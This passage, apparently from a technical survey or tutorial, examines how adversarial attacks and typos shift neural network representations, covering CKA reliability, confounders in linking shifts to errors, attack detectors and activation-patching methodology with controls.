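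They calculate how much of an attack's harm carries over between two networks related by a rotation Q. The most harmful attack of a given length pushes the first network's representation along its readout weights w. The same push does cos θ times as much harm to the second network, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, cos θ has mean 0 and variance 1/H. With H = 900, its average size, ignoring sign, is about 2.7%, and half the time the push moves the score the opposite way. By their bound, the chance that its size exceeds 20% is below one in ten million.

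Gupta and colleagues then trained ten copies of an image classifier, ResNet18, that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel perturbations optimised on some copies worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Perturbations of later-layer activations fooled the copies they were made for but rarely the others, and those at layer 1 transferred occasionally. For language models, they optimised 80 artificial token vectors placed before the prompt. These mostly failed on independently trained models but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning.

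Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the formula is only a guide. The experiments still suggest that the average direction in which typos move one sentiment classifier's embedding may be irrelevant in a second classifier trained from another random start, even if typos cause the same errors in both. Investigators therefore have to measure that direction again in each network.

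### How reliable CKA is

CKA was meant to avoid such problems. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues observed that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot give meaningful similarities when the representations have more dimensions than there are data points. CKA is unaffected only by rotations and uniform scaling, so it still works in that case. It became a standard tool and was later criticized.

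Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied how to change CKA while preserving what a network does. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they took two identical sets of representations and moved a single example in one of them. This lowered CKA almost to zero, although a classifier could still separate the classes just as well. This happens because an example that lies very far away dominates L, so CKA depends almost entirely on it. For 10,000 embeddings spread equally in all 900 directions, moving one ever further away takes CKA towards about √900 / 10,000 = 0.003. Davari and colleagues call for caution in using such measures.

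CKA can also be far too high when there are few inputs. Each input's inner product with itself is large in both K and L, and these diagonal terms raise the score even if the representations have nothing in common. For two unrelated representations made of independent random numbers, with n inputs and d dimensions each, the ordinary estimate is about d / (d + n), or 0.9 with 900 dimensions and 100 inputs. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to representations, or shuffling which inputs were paired, raised the ordinary CKA score. It therefore uses a corrected version, which can take negative values.

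The correction reduces this bias but cannot remove it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. They analyse a related distance without the normalising denominator,

CKD² = ‖K‖² + ‖L‖² − 2⟨K, L⟩,

where K and L now stand for the centred inner products over the whole population. This distance does have an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. Xiong and colleagues do not recommend it over other measures in general. Without the denominator, it also changes when someone rescales a layer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes another approach and calibrates any bounded similarity score against the values that arise by chance.

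Neither remedy addresses what CKA should ignore. Armenta multiplied each neuron in three large image networks by its own random factor between 0 and 2, then adjusted the other weights to keep each network's function exactly the same. With 25,000 images and a corrected estimate, CKA between the old and new embeddings averaged 0.90 to 0.94. Pairs of different architectures scored 0.36 to 0.54, and a trained network scored at most 0.06 against an untrained one. CKA therefore rated functionally identical pairs well above the others, but a drop from 1 to 0.9 need not mean that anything relevant to the labels has changed.

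A high CKA value can be equally misleading. CKA between some of Gupta and colleagues' independently trained language models was as high as 0.99, while the average cosine similarity of their representations was below 0.05. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating a representation leaves CKA unchanged but affects the later layers of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues also used only 100 prompts, so small-sample bias may have raised their CKA values. CKA is still a reasonable summary of how similar two large sets of representations are. In one comparison described in the 2023 survey, it tracked differences in behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation, though the survey also reports tests in which no measure was consistently best.

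### Tracing a shift through depth

When Liao and colleagues traced the shift through the layers of Inception v3 in 2017, they used the relative distance

Eₗ = ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖ / ‖hₗ(x)‖,

where l is the layer and ‖·‖ here adds up absolute values instead of squares. They averaged it over 30 attacked images and called the growth they saw "error amplification". Their denoisers gave the most informative curves. Images from the denoiser trained to restore pixels started with a much reduced perturbation, but by the top layer their shift was close to that of the undefended attack. Images from the denoiser trained to restore logits had more pixel noise than the attacked images themselves, yet their final shift was close to that of random noise. A small perturbation in the pixels can therefore become a large shift at the top, and a larger one can end up small.

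How much a shift appears to grow depends on the normalisation. In this invented example, the same measurements give three different answers:

| | Early layer | Late layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Divided by the length of the clean representation (10, then 20) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 times |
| Divided by the median distance between clean inputs (5, then 20) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

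In the last row, the network has spread all inputs further apart, so the attack has not been amplified relative to ordinary differences between inputs. Liao and colleagues' comparison with random noise is more robust than the growth of any single curve. At a given layer, the shifts of the attacked and noisy versions of an image are both divided by ‖hₗ(x)‖, which cancels in the ratio of the two shifts. Their finding that the attack's shift far exceeded that of noise at the top of the network therefore does not depend on the choice of ‖hₗ(x)‖ as the denominator, although it does depend on the strength of the pixel noise.

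### Matrix displacement and logit displacement

Armenta's alternative to hidden activations is a matrix that depends only on the function the network computes near an input. A ReLU network is linear close to a given image, so each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights stay the same until some neuron switches on or off. The matrix has one row per class, which lists each pixel's contribution to that class's logit, followed by the constant, so each row adds up to the logit. Rotating or rescaling a hidden layer does not change the matrix if the network still computes the same function.

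An attack changes these contributions, and many of the changes can cancel when they are added up. Armenta measures this with

A = (logit displacement / matrix displacement)²,

where each displacement is the Euclidean distance between the clean and the attacked version. Changing a single pixel without switching any neuron gives exactly 1. Independent random changes to all the pixels also give about 1 on average if no neuron switches, and changes whose effects on the logits reinforce each other give more.

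Across six attacks on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, the median A ranged from 0.01 to 0.23, so the logits typically moved between a tenth and a half as far as the matrix. Attacks are designed to make their pixel changes reinforce each other, so Armenta conjectures that A is this low because attacked images have crossed into regions where many neurons have switched. A pilot on one other network gives this some support. An exception was PGD on AlexNet, an older and shallower network, where the median was 1.72. The ranking of the attacks by A mostly reflects how far each one pushes the logits past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes and has low values, while PGD keeps going and has higher ones.

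The matrix solves the problem of rotated and rescaled representations, but using it did not improve attack detection. In a test on AlexNet, detectors using ordinary activations from the layer before the readout beat those using the matrix for five of six detector types and on all 16 attacks.

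## Checking whether the shift predicts the error

If some feature of a representation shift causes a classifier's errors, the classifier will usually err more often on inputs whose shifts have more of that feature. An investigator can check this using only clean and perturbed runs, before intervening inside the network. But stronger perturbations produce both longer shifts and more errors, so in a sample that mixes weak and strong perturbations, almost any measure of the shift will appear to predict the errors, whether or not the feature it measures causes them.

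### Comparing errors with survivors

The investigator starts with inputs that the classifier labels correctly when they are clean. They perturb all of these inputs and separate the errors, which now get a wrong label, from the survivors, which still get the right one. They then test whether the chosen measure of the shift tends to be larger for the errors. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a larger value than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the measure does not distinguish the two groups, and 1 means that it separates them completely. With 50 errors, 350 survivors and no real association, the standard error of the AUROC is √(401 / (12 × 50 × 350)) ≈ 0.044, so anything between about 0.41 and 0.59 could be due to chance.

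*BlackboxBench* (2023) informally makes this kind of comparison for attacks on image classifiers, using maps of the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier. The highlighted area gradually moved off the object during successful attacks but stayed on it during failed ones. *BlackboxBench* concludes that this movement leads to the error. But if a map shows what supports the winning class, the highlighted area can also move because the winning class has changed, in which case the error explains the movement.

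A fair comparison holds the strength of the perturbation and the clean margin fixed. For a sentiment classifier, the investigator could put one typo in every review, sort the reviews into narrow bands by clean margin, and compare, within each band, the shifts of the reviews that become misclassified with the shifts of those that are still classified correctly.

Movement along the readout direction passes this test automatically. If the readout is linear and the strongest competing class stays the same, this movement determines the change in margin. Among inputs with the same clean margin, it therefore predicts the errors perfectly in any network, trained or not. The test is informative only for features that don't determine the change in margin by arithmetic alone, such as the length of the shift, its component along the average typo direction, or the shift at an earlier layer.

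### Strength, clean margin and selection

The effect of perturbation strength is clearest when the same input is tested at several strengths. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) prepared 4,200 French questions in three versions: the original, a lightly altered one, and a heavily altered one that keeps the light edits and adds more. The accuracy of the language model Qwen3-8B fell from 74.0% on the originals to 73.2% on the light versions and 72.2% on the heavy ones, and the other five models also lost accuracy at each step. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rephrased problems. Models lost 19.6% of their correct answers when the rephrasing kept a problem roughly the same length, and 34.7% when it more than doubled the length.

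The clean margin matters because some inputs are close to an error before they are perturbed. Yu and colleagues found that changes from right to wrong answers were concentrated among questions with small margins. In *The Wording Effect*, models lost 38.1% of the correct answers they had given with low confidence and 18.5% of those they had given with high confidence. Starting confidence therefore matters a good deal but leaves many losses unexplained. For image classifiers trained to resist attacks, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) shows that the clean logit margin can identify the images that an attack could flip. In an undefended network, an attack can often flip every image, so there may be no unflipped images for comparison.

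A small clean margin distorts the comparison only if it also goes with larger shifts, which can easily happen. In a short review, one misspelled word makes up more of the averaged embedding, so the typo causes a longer shift. A short review may also have a smaller margin, because fewer words support its label. In this invented example, 400 reviews have one typo each:

| Clean margin | Small shift | Large shift |
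|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 8 errors in 160 reviews (5%) | 2 errors in 40 reviews (5%) |
| Below 1 | 12 errors in 40 reviews (30%) | 48 errors in 160 reviews (30%) |
| All reviews | 20 errors in 200 reviews (10%) | 50 errors in 200 reviews (25%) |

Across all reviews, those with large shifts produce two and a half times as many errors, and the size of the shift predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.63, well outside the range of chance. But among reviews with similar margins, the size of the shift does not predict errors.

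Such an adjustment should include only quantities determined before the input is perturbed. The perturbed margin determines whether the classifier errs, so adjusting for it would hide the effect of every cause of the error. If the claim is that a shift at an early layer causes errors through a shift at a later layer, adjusting for the later shift is also a mistake.

Attacks add a selection problem. Suppose an attack moves an image in steps of length 1 and stops when the label changes or after ten steps. A fragile image's label changes after two steps, while a resistant image's label stays the same through all ten. The resistant image will probably have the longer shift, even if every step brings both images closer to an error. Discarding the failed attacks doesn't help, because it leaves only images whose labels changed. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which compares about 100,000 matched pairs of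 clean and attacked runs, keeps failed attacks in its analysis for this reason and reports that large shifts can also accompany harmless changes.

Investigators can correct this for images by taking the same number of steps on every image and keeping all the results. Typos allow an even better comparison, because Pruthi and colleagues' attack tries one permitted edit after another on the same review. If investigators let the search run to the end, they can compare the edits that flip the label with those that don't, and both groups will have the same clean margin and number of typos.

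### Cheaper predictors

A measure from inside the network should also predict errors better than quantities available without looking inside it. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in a set differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They called a language model sensitive to a set if changing the detail cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to half of the 140 sets in the main test.

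A linear probe on the model's layer 18 activations predicted which sets these were with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier given only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.727, and Mishra and colleagues judge the two comparable. Their probe uses the representation itself, not a shift, but shifts need the same kind of comparison. If the clean margin and the perturbation strength together predict errors as well as the shift does, the association gives little reason to single out the shift.

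In the same experiment, the type of irrelevant detail probably confounds the probe's score. A probe at layer 16 scored 0.820 overall on 15 sets written after it was trained, but only 0.667 to 0.688 among sets with the same type of detail. Some types affect the model far more often than others. In the main test, the model was sensitive to 34% of the sets that added an irrelevant variable and to all five that restated a quantity in different units. A probe can therefore score well partly by recognising the type. The probe's scores are all rough because they come from only 15 sets. Mishra and colleagues tested causation separately, by disabling attention heads.

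### Forty-eight digit classifiers

Ismalej and colleagues compared whole networks instead of single inputs. They trained 48 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits per network. They trained three networks only on clean images and the other 45 on attacked images, using three random starting points for each combination of three kinds of attack and five limits on the attack's size. The attacks were FGSM, the ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ₂ attack, which changes the image by a fixed Euclidean length.

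At the three higher limits, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost 4.4, 8.9 and 17.3 points of accuracy against their own attack, while the FGSM-trained networks lost 10.5, 18.6 and 32.6 against theirs. But averaged over all three attacks, the ℓ∞-trained networks had the largest shifts of any defended networks, at 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233 of the median distance between two clean images. If larger shifts cause more errors, one would expect the ℓ∞-trained networks to have smaller shifts than the FGSM-trained ones.

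Ismalej and colleagues' own explanation is that the attacks were not equally difficult. At a nominal limit of 8/255, an undefended network lost 23.2 points under FGSM and only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. FGSM did more damage at that limit because it changed the images more, by an average length of 0.67 compared with 0.16 for the ℓ∞ attack. At a limit of 2/255, FGSM changed the images by about 0.17, and the undefended network lost 3.9 points. So for changes of about the same length, the ℓ∞ attack did slightly more damage.

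The reversed ranking also compares accuracy under one attack with shifts averaged over three. It disappeared when all the networks faced FGSM, and it also disappears when each network's shift is measured under its own attack. These are the figures for the highest limit:

| Network | Accuracy lost, own attack | Shift, own attack | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Shift, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained | 17.3 points | 0.133 | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
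| FGSM-trained | 32.6 points | 0.206 | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| Undefended | – | – | 85.6 points | 0.414 |

However, the loss of accuracy is not proportional to the shift. Training against the ℓ∞ attack reduced the shift under FGSM by more than a quarter, but it reduced the loss of accuracy by less than a sixth.

The agreement between the rankings is still weak evidence that the shifts cause the errors. Training on attacked images changes the margins and the readout as well as the shifts, and any of these could account for the better accuracy. The averages also combine misclassified and correctly classified images, so they cannot show whether the images whose representations shifted most were the ones the network misclassified. Testing this would require comparing the shifts of the two groups within each network, preferably using the 64 numbers that the readout receives instead of the three-dimensional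 embedding behind these figures.

### Recognising an attack

Some features of a shift distinguish attacked images from harmlessly altered ones very well. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how much the shift grows from one stage of a network to the next. For stage k, with Dₖ numbers in its representation, they compute

dₖ = ‖hₖ(x′) − hₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

and then the growth dₖ₊₁ / dₖ, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Random crops, mirror images and random noise supplied the normal range for each stage, whose upper bound was the mean growth plus three standard deviations. An altered image meets the criterion if its growth exceeds the bound at any stage.

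Across four networks and three image datasets, 3.6% of the harmless alterations and 87.5% of the attacks met the criterion. On average, one stage accounted for 70% of the total growth in attacked images. The figure for harmless alterations is low partly because Yun and colleagues set the bounds using the same kinds of alteration, but the difference between harmless alterations and attacks is still large.

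Yun and colleagues counted every attack they generated, whether or not it changed the label, so their result is weak evidence about errors. Suppose that 875 of 1,000 attacked images meet the criterion, and that the classifier mislabels 700 of them. If it also mislabels 100 of the other 125, the error rate is 80% in both groups. The criterion would then detect attacks well but have no association with the errors they cause. Detection also did not increase with the strength of the attack. The criterion detected 93.9% of FGSM images and 79.8% of images from AutoAttack, which combines several much stronger attacks.

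Yun and colleagues' detector has to work without the clean image, so it checks whether an image's earlier activations can be reconstructed from its final embedding, and combines this with a test of how stable the output is. They set one threshold to flag 5% of clean images. They then tested it on images with strong random noise, keeping only those whose predicted label had not changed, and it still flagged 17.5% of them. In a separate test, the detector flagged 78.8% of heavily pixelated images. The detector measures how unusual an image is for the network, and these images were unusual, but an unusual image is not necessarily misclassified. Attacks adapted to the detector also evade it much more often than other attacks.

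### Corrupted images and broken clusters

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, looked for a link between accuracy and the way a network groups its inputs. They gave the image classifier ViT-B/16 sets of 200 pictures, 20 from each of ten classes, corrupted with noise, motion blur, fog or JPEG compression at three severities. They put two pictures in the same cluster if their representations in the last encoder layer lay within a chosen distance of each other, or if a chain of such neighbours connected them. The purity of a class is the share of its pictures in its largest cluster.

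Average class purity fell with accuracy. Clean pictures gave 95.8% accuracy and a purity of 0.87, while the strongest noise gave 68.3% and 0.37. The number of clusters rose from 33 to 128. A second measure, the share of pictures that belong to the majority class of their cluster, stayed between 0.92 and 0.96. Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption splits classes into pieces without mixing them. But the second measure is hard to interpret when 200 pictures form 128 clusters, because at least 56 of those clusters must contain a single picture, and a picture alone in its cluster always belongs to the majority class.

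Severity is a confounder, since heavier corruption could independently break up the clusters and cause the errors. Purity also tracks accuracy less closely across different types of corruption. Motion blur at the highest severity gave a purity of 0.52 and an accuracy of 81.8%, while noise at the middle severity gave a higher purity, 0.57, but a lower accuracy, 75.2%. The figures are averages over classes, so they don't show whether the network mislabelled the same images that separated from their class.

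Purity can fall even when the network and the pictures are unaltered. When Athreya and Rosen sampled very uneven numbers of pictures per class, classes with at most five pictures had an average purity of 0.77, compared with 0.91 for classes with at least 15, and accuracy stayed near 96%. In another network, ResNet-50, storing the weights as 8-bit integers changed how the clusters merged but left accuracy at 89.5%.

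### What the association can establish

David and colleagues found that ordinary typos impaired the probe they tested but hardly changed the language model's own response, so the same shift can harm one readout and not another. An association between the shift and a probe's errors is therefore evidence about the probe. Explaining the classifier's errors requires repeating the measurement with the classifier's own labels.

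Even with the right readout, a feature that has no effect on the output can be perfectly associated with errors. In the sentiment classifier with a two-number embedding, the second number affects neither logit. Suppose each typo in a positive review lowers the first number by some amount a and raises the second by 5a. Among positive reviews with the same clean margin, the errors are exactly those where the second number moved furthest, so its AUROC is 1, but restoring it would correct none of them. An association that remains strong after adjusting for perturbation strength and clean margin justifies using the feature as a warning sign on similar inputs and makes it a good candidate for an intervention, but does not justify a repair aimed at that feature.

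The length of a shift can have a large effect on errors and still predict them only modestly. In the 100-dimensional example with a clean margin of 2, random shifts of length 10 flip about 2.3% of labels, and shifts of length 20 flip about 16%, or seven times as many. But in an equal mixture of the two, length predicts the errors with an AUROC of only about 0.71, because most of the longer shifts still point in directions that don't change the label. Holding the perturbation strength fixed can lower the AUROC further, because the shifts then vary little in length. A measure with a low AUROC is a poor guide to which inputs will fail, whatever its causal role.

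An association can also be missing because something other than the shift determines which inputs fail. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typos diverted Llama-3.1-8B's attention less on school mathematics problems than on yes-or-no questions, but reduced its accuracy several times as much on the mathematics problems. The paper attributes the difference to whether the model could recover the disrupted information from elsewhere in the prompt.

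In the extreme case, the shift is the same for every input, so it can't predict which inputs fail even if it causes every error. Suppose every typo lowers the margin by 2, and the clean margins range from 1 to 5. The classifier then errs on all reviews with a clean margin below 2 and no others. The AUROC of the shift is 0.5, but undoing the shift would correct every error. A lack of association is evidence against the claim that reviews with larger shifts fail more often only if the shifts vary and the sample is large enough to show a difference.

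## Exchanging activations between the clean and the perturbed run

Testing whether a feature of a representation shift causes an error requires changing that feature inside the network and observing the predicted label. Restoring patches do this by copying activations from the clean run into the perturbed run, and corrupting patches copy them from the perturbed run into the clean run. Most practical advice on activation patching comes from research on language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the results depend heavily on how the researcher perturbs the input and scores the output.

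### The procedure

1. Choose pairs of inputs that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, left out images that their networks mislabelled even when clean, because the attack did not cause those errors.
2. Run the network on both versions, and store the logits and the activations of every layer of interest.
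3. Choose the unit to patch, such as a layer, a channel, a neuron, a direction or a token position.
4. Run the network again on one version. At the chosen unit, overwrite the activations with the stored ones from the other version, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Score the patched run by comparing its logits and label with those of the two unpatched runs.
6. Repeat for every pair and every unit under test.

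*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of negative instructions to language models, includes a useful check that the code reproduces the unpatched output exactly when nothing is patched.

Patching a direction v of length 1 changes only the component of the representation along v. With Δ = h(x′) − h(x) as before, a restoring patch replaces h(x′) with h(x′) − (v · Δ)v, and a corrupting patch replaces h(x) with h(x) + (v · Δ)v. Patching a single neuron is the special case in which v points along that neuron's axis (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu use "neuron" for a whole filter in an image network, so each of their patches replaces an entire feature map.

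In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with large units and then narrowing the search. But patching several neighbouring layers together can make a weak effect look strong. When Zhang and Nanda did this, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects from patching the same layers one at a time. They recommend trying single layers first and attributing a joint effect to the whole group.

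A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that determine the answer should be a country. Similarly, patching between a clean review and a misspelled one will not reveal parts of a sentiment classifier that respond the same way to both, even if the classifier depends on them heavily.

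The results also depend on the kind of perturbation. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding strong random noise to the word's vector. Noise produced peaks two to five times as high in a test of factual recall, but swaps gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, they attended in the same way with the names' roles exchanged, but noise split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. An investigator testing a claim about typos should therefore use typos, even though noise is easier to generate.

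### Scoring a patch

Let LD be the correct class's logit minus the logit of the wrong class that the classifier chose for the perturbed input. The normalised effect of a restoring patch is

effect = (LD patched − LD perturbed) / (LD clean − LD perturbed).

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch restores the clean logit difference. Zhang and Nanda use this formula, and *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model.

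Suppose a sentiment classifier has a logit difference of 4 on a clean review, −2 on the misspelled version and 1 after a patch. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The label is fully restored, because the logit difference is positive again, although half of the lost difference is still missing. In general, the correct class overtakes the wrong one when the effect exceeds

−LD perturbed / (LD clean − LD perturbed),

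which here is 2/6, or about 0.33. If an attack had pushed the logit difference down to −20, this threshold would be 20/24, or about 0.83, and an effect of 0.5 would leave the label wrong. If the attack had stopped at −0.1, an effect of just over 0.02 would be enough. The investigator should therefore report both the average effect and the share of labels that the patch corrects. With more than two classes, it is also necessary to check that a third class has not come out on top.

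A patch that damages the network can also raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the wrong class usually has a much higher logit than the correct one in the perturbed run, so anything that brings the two logits closer together raises the difference. If the patch makes them equal, the difference is 0, which gives an effect of 0.33 in the first example and 0.83 when the attack lowers the difference to −20. A high effect against a strong attack may therefore be weak evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two logits separately to see whether the patch raised the correct one or only lowered the wrong one.

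Both papers generally prefer the logit difference to the probability of the correct answer. With two classes, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 adds 1.6 percentage points to that probability, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. Measuring probability can also miss components that make the output worse. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the perturbed run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Their probability-based measure missed a harmful attention head that the logit difference revealed.

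Fragile inputs can dominate the average effect over pairs because their denominators are small. Suppose a patch raises the logit difference by 0.6 for each of two reviews, where the typo had lowered it by 6 in one and 0.3 in the other. The effects are 0.1 and 2, and their average is 1.05. Dividing the average gain by the average loss gives 0.19, which describes the patch better. Asiaee instead clips every effect to the range from 0 to 1. This limits the influence of fragile inputs but hides harm, because negative effects become 0. If a patch has an effect of 0.2 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the other half, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.1 after.

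### Why both directions are needed

The effect of a corrupting patch is (LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD perturbed), so 1 means that the patch does as much harm as the whole perturbation. Suppose a perturbation shifts two components, a and b, and lowers the logit difference from 4 to −2. The effects depend on how the rest of the network combines the two shifts:

| Patch | Error needs both shifts | Either shift is enough | The shifts add up |
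|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a or b alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt a or b alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corrupt both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns follow the same pattern as the earlier two-channel example. Restoring one component at a time misses both shifts when either is enough to cause the error, and corrupting one component at a time misses both when the error needs them together.

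When the effects of the two shifts are additive, each shift lowers the logit difference by 3. Restoring *a* alone raises it from −2 to 1, and corrupting *a* alone lowers it from 4 to 1, so the label is correct both times. The labels would be the same in the network where neither shift does harm without the other. Effect sizes distinguish the two networks, since both interventions have an effect of 0.5 only when the shifts are additive.

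Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring patches "denoising" and corrupting patches "noising". They use logic gates to describe what the correct answer needs, which can be confusing when the question is what causes the error. In their AND gate, the correct answer needs both components intact, so either shift is enough to cause the error. In their OR gate, one intact component is enough for the correct answer, so the error needs both shifts. They likewise say that a successful restoring patch shows that the clean activations are sufficient for the correct behaviour, which is equivalent to saying the shift was necessary for the error.

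In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) patched in both directions to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only with corrupting patches, as part of an OR gate if they found it only with restoring patches, and as additive if they found it with both. They then removed one or two connections from each gate. In AND gates, removing one did about as much harm as removing two. In OR gates, removing one did little harm, and in additive gates, removing two did much more harm than removing one. The sorting works only if both searches keep similar numbers of connections, because if one keeps many more, some additive connections will appear to belong to an AND or OR gate.

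According to Chen and colleagues, most searches of this kind use only corrupting patches, so they can miss components that back each other up. Some backups become active only when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which such backups made up for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. The measured effect of corrupting that component would then be only about 30% of its normal contribution.

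Components that act in sequence need a more precise patch. Suppose restoring an early channel a corrects the label, and a later channel b takes a as part of its input. The shift in a might reach the output only through b, or directly while b amplifies it. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it sends the restored value of a to one chosen later component while every other component still receives the perturbed value. It is therefore suited to testing claims that a network amplifies a shift from layer to layer.

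### Controls

Even a large effect has several possible explanations. Each of these controls rules one out:

| Control | What the investigator does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full patch | Restores the whole layer | The code is faulty or copies activations to the wrong places |
| Random patch | Moves the same unit equally far in a random direction | Almost any push corrects the label |
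| Another clean input | Copies the unit from an unrelated clean input | The patch supplies a label, or only removes activity |
| Benign perturbation | Copies the unit from a harmlessly altered version into the clean run | Any shift at that place causes errors |
| Other components | Patches equally large sets elsewhere in the layer | Any set of that size would work |

The effect of a full patch is an approximate upper limit on the effect of a partial one. Patching a complete layer that no connections bypass must have an effect of exactly 1, so any other value indicates a mistake. Patching one token position usually has a smaller effect. If restoring everything at a position has an effect of 0.6 and restoring one direction there has an effect of 0.5, that direction accounts for most of what the position can contribute. A partial patch can exceed the full one by leaving out components that,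 when restored, reduce support for the correct answer.

A random patch is a weak control in a large layer, because in 900 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction that the later layers respond to. A stricter control is to add the difference between two other clean inputs' activations at that layer, rescaled to the length of the real patch. The later layers are more likely to respond to such differences, since they occur between ordinary inputs.

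Copying activations from unrelated inputs is especially informative in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer. Suppose a patch corrects 70% of the errors on positive reviews, and activations from unrelated positive reviews correct 68%. The patch then works mainly by adding evidence for "positive", which might override an error with almost any cause. If activations from clean negative reviews also correct 65%, removing the perturbed activity is enough to correct most of the errors, whatever replaces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated states as a control, along with disabling the component and testing on new families of prompts.

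The benign perturbation should resemble the harmful one as closely as possible. For a typo, it could be another misspelling of the same word that doesn't cause an error, preferably one that changes the patched unit's activation by about the same amount. If copying the activation from this version into the clean run causes as many errors as copying it from the harmful version, the network may simply be sensitive to any patch at that point.

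In a small layer, an investigator can compare a set of components with every other set of the same size. Coppola and Lee copied channel activations from attacked runs into clean runs and tried all 560 sets of three among the 16 channels of one network's first layer. In larger layers, the investigator can draw sets at random, as *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) does with subnetworks. If at least 10% of all sets worked as well as the proposed one, the chance that 29 random sets would all do worse is at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If all 29 do worse, the investigator can therefore reject that possibility at the usual 5% level.

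Sets with the same number of channels can account for very different amounts of the shift. Coppola and Lee found that the channels that did the most harm tended to have larger weights, which would also enlarge any perturbation passing through them. A test of whether certain channels matter for some reason other than the size of their shifts should therefore use comparison sets that match the proposed set in both number of channels and total shift.

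### When the tokens do not line up

Positions in a clean image and its perturbed version usually line up, unless the perturbation moves the picture. In text, a typo that adds tokens shifts every later word. If token 6 of a clean review splits into three tokens when misspelled, the next word moves from token 7 to token 9. Copying token 7 of the clean run into token 7 of the perturbed run would then overwrite part of the misspelled word with the next word's vector. The library *reward-lens* (2026), which patches models that score language models' answers, handles texts of unequal length by copying position by position up to the end of the shorter one. This is safe for an identical opening, but it can pair unrelated words after the first difference in length.

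One solution is to use only perturbations that keep the number of tokens the same, as Zhang and Nanda do when they swap words. For typos, this rule would limit the claim to those that don't change the token count. It would exclude many typos that break a familiar word into fragments, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be the kind that causes errors.

Another solution is to match words instead of positions. The investigator copies the vector of each unchanged word to that word's position in the perturbed run. The misspelled word has three vectors in the perturbed run and one in the clean run, so the investigator must decide whether to copy the clean vector into all three places or only one, and should report whether the choice changes the result. Patching a whole group of tokens with the same role can also help. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), for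 example, selects every token that overlaps the question in a prompt.

Even correctly matched vectors may contain information about their old positions. A harmless typo that adds the same number of tokens can serve as a control. If patching between the clean review and the version with the harmless typo changes the logits noticeably, some of the effect measured for the harmful typo probably comes from the change in position. Patching the averaged embedding avoids this problem because each review has exactly one, but it cannot show where in the text the harm arises.

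### Searching among thousands of components

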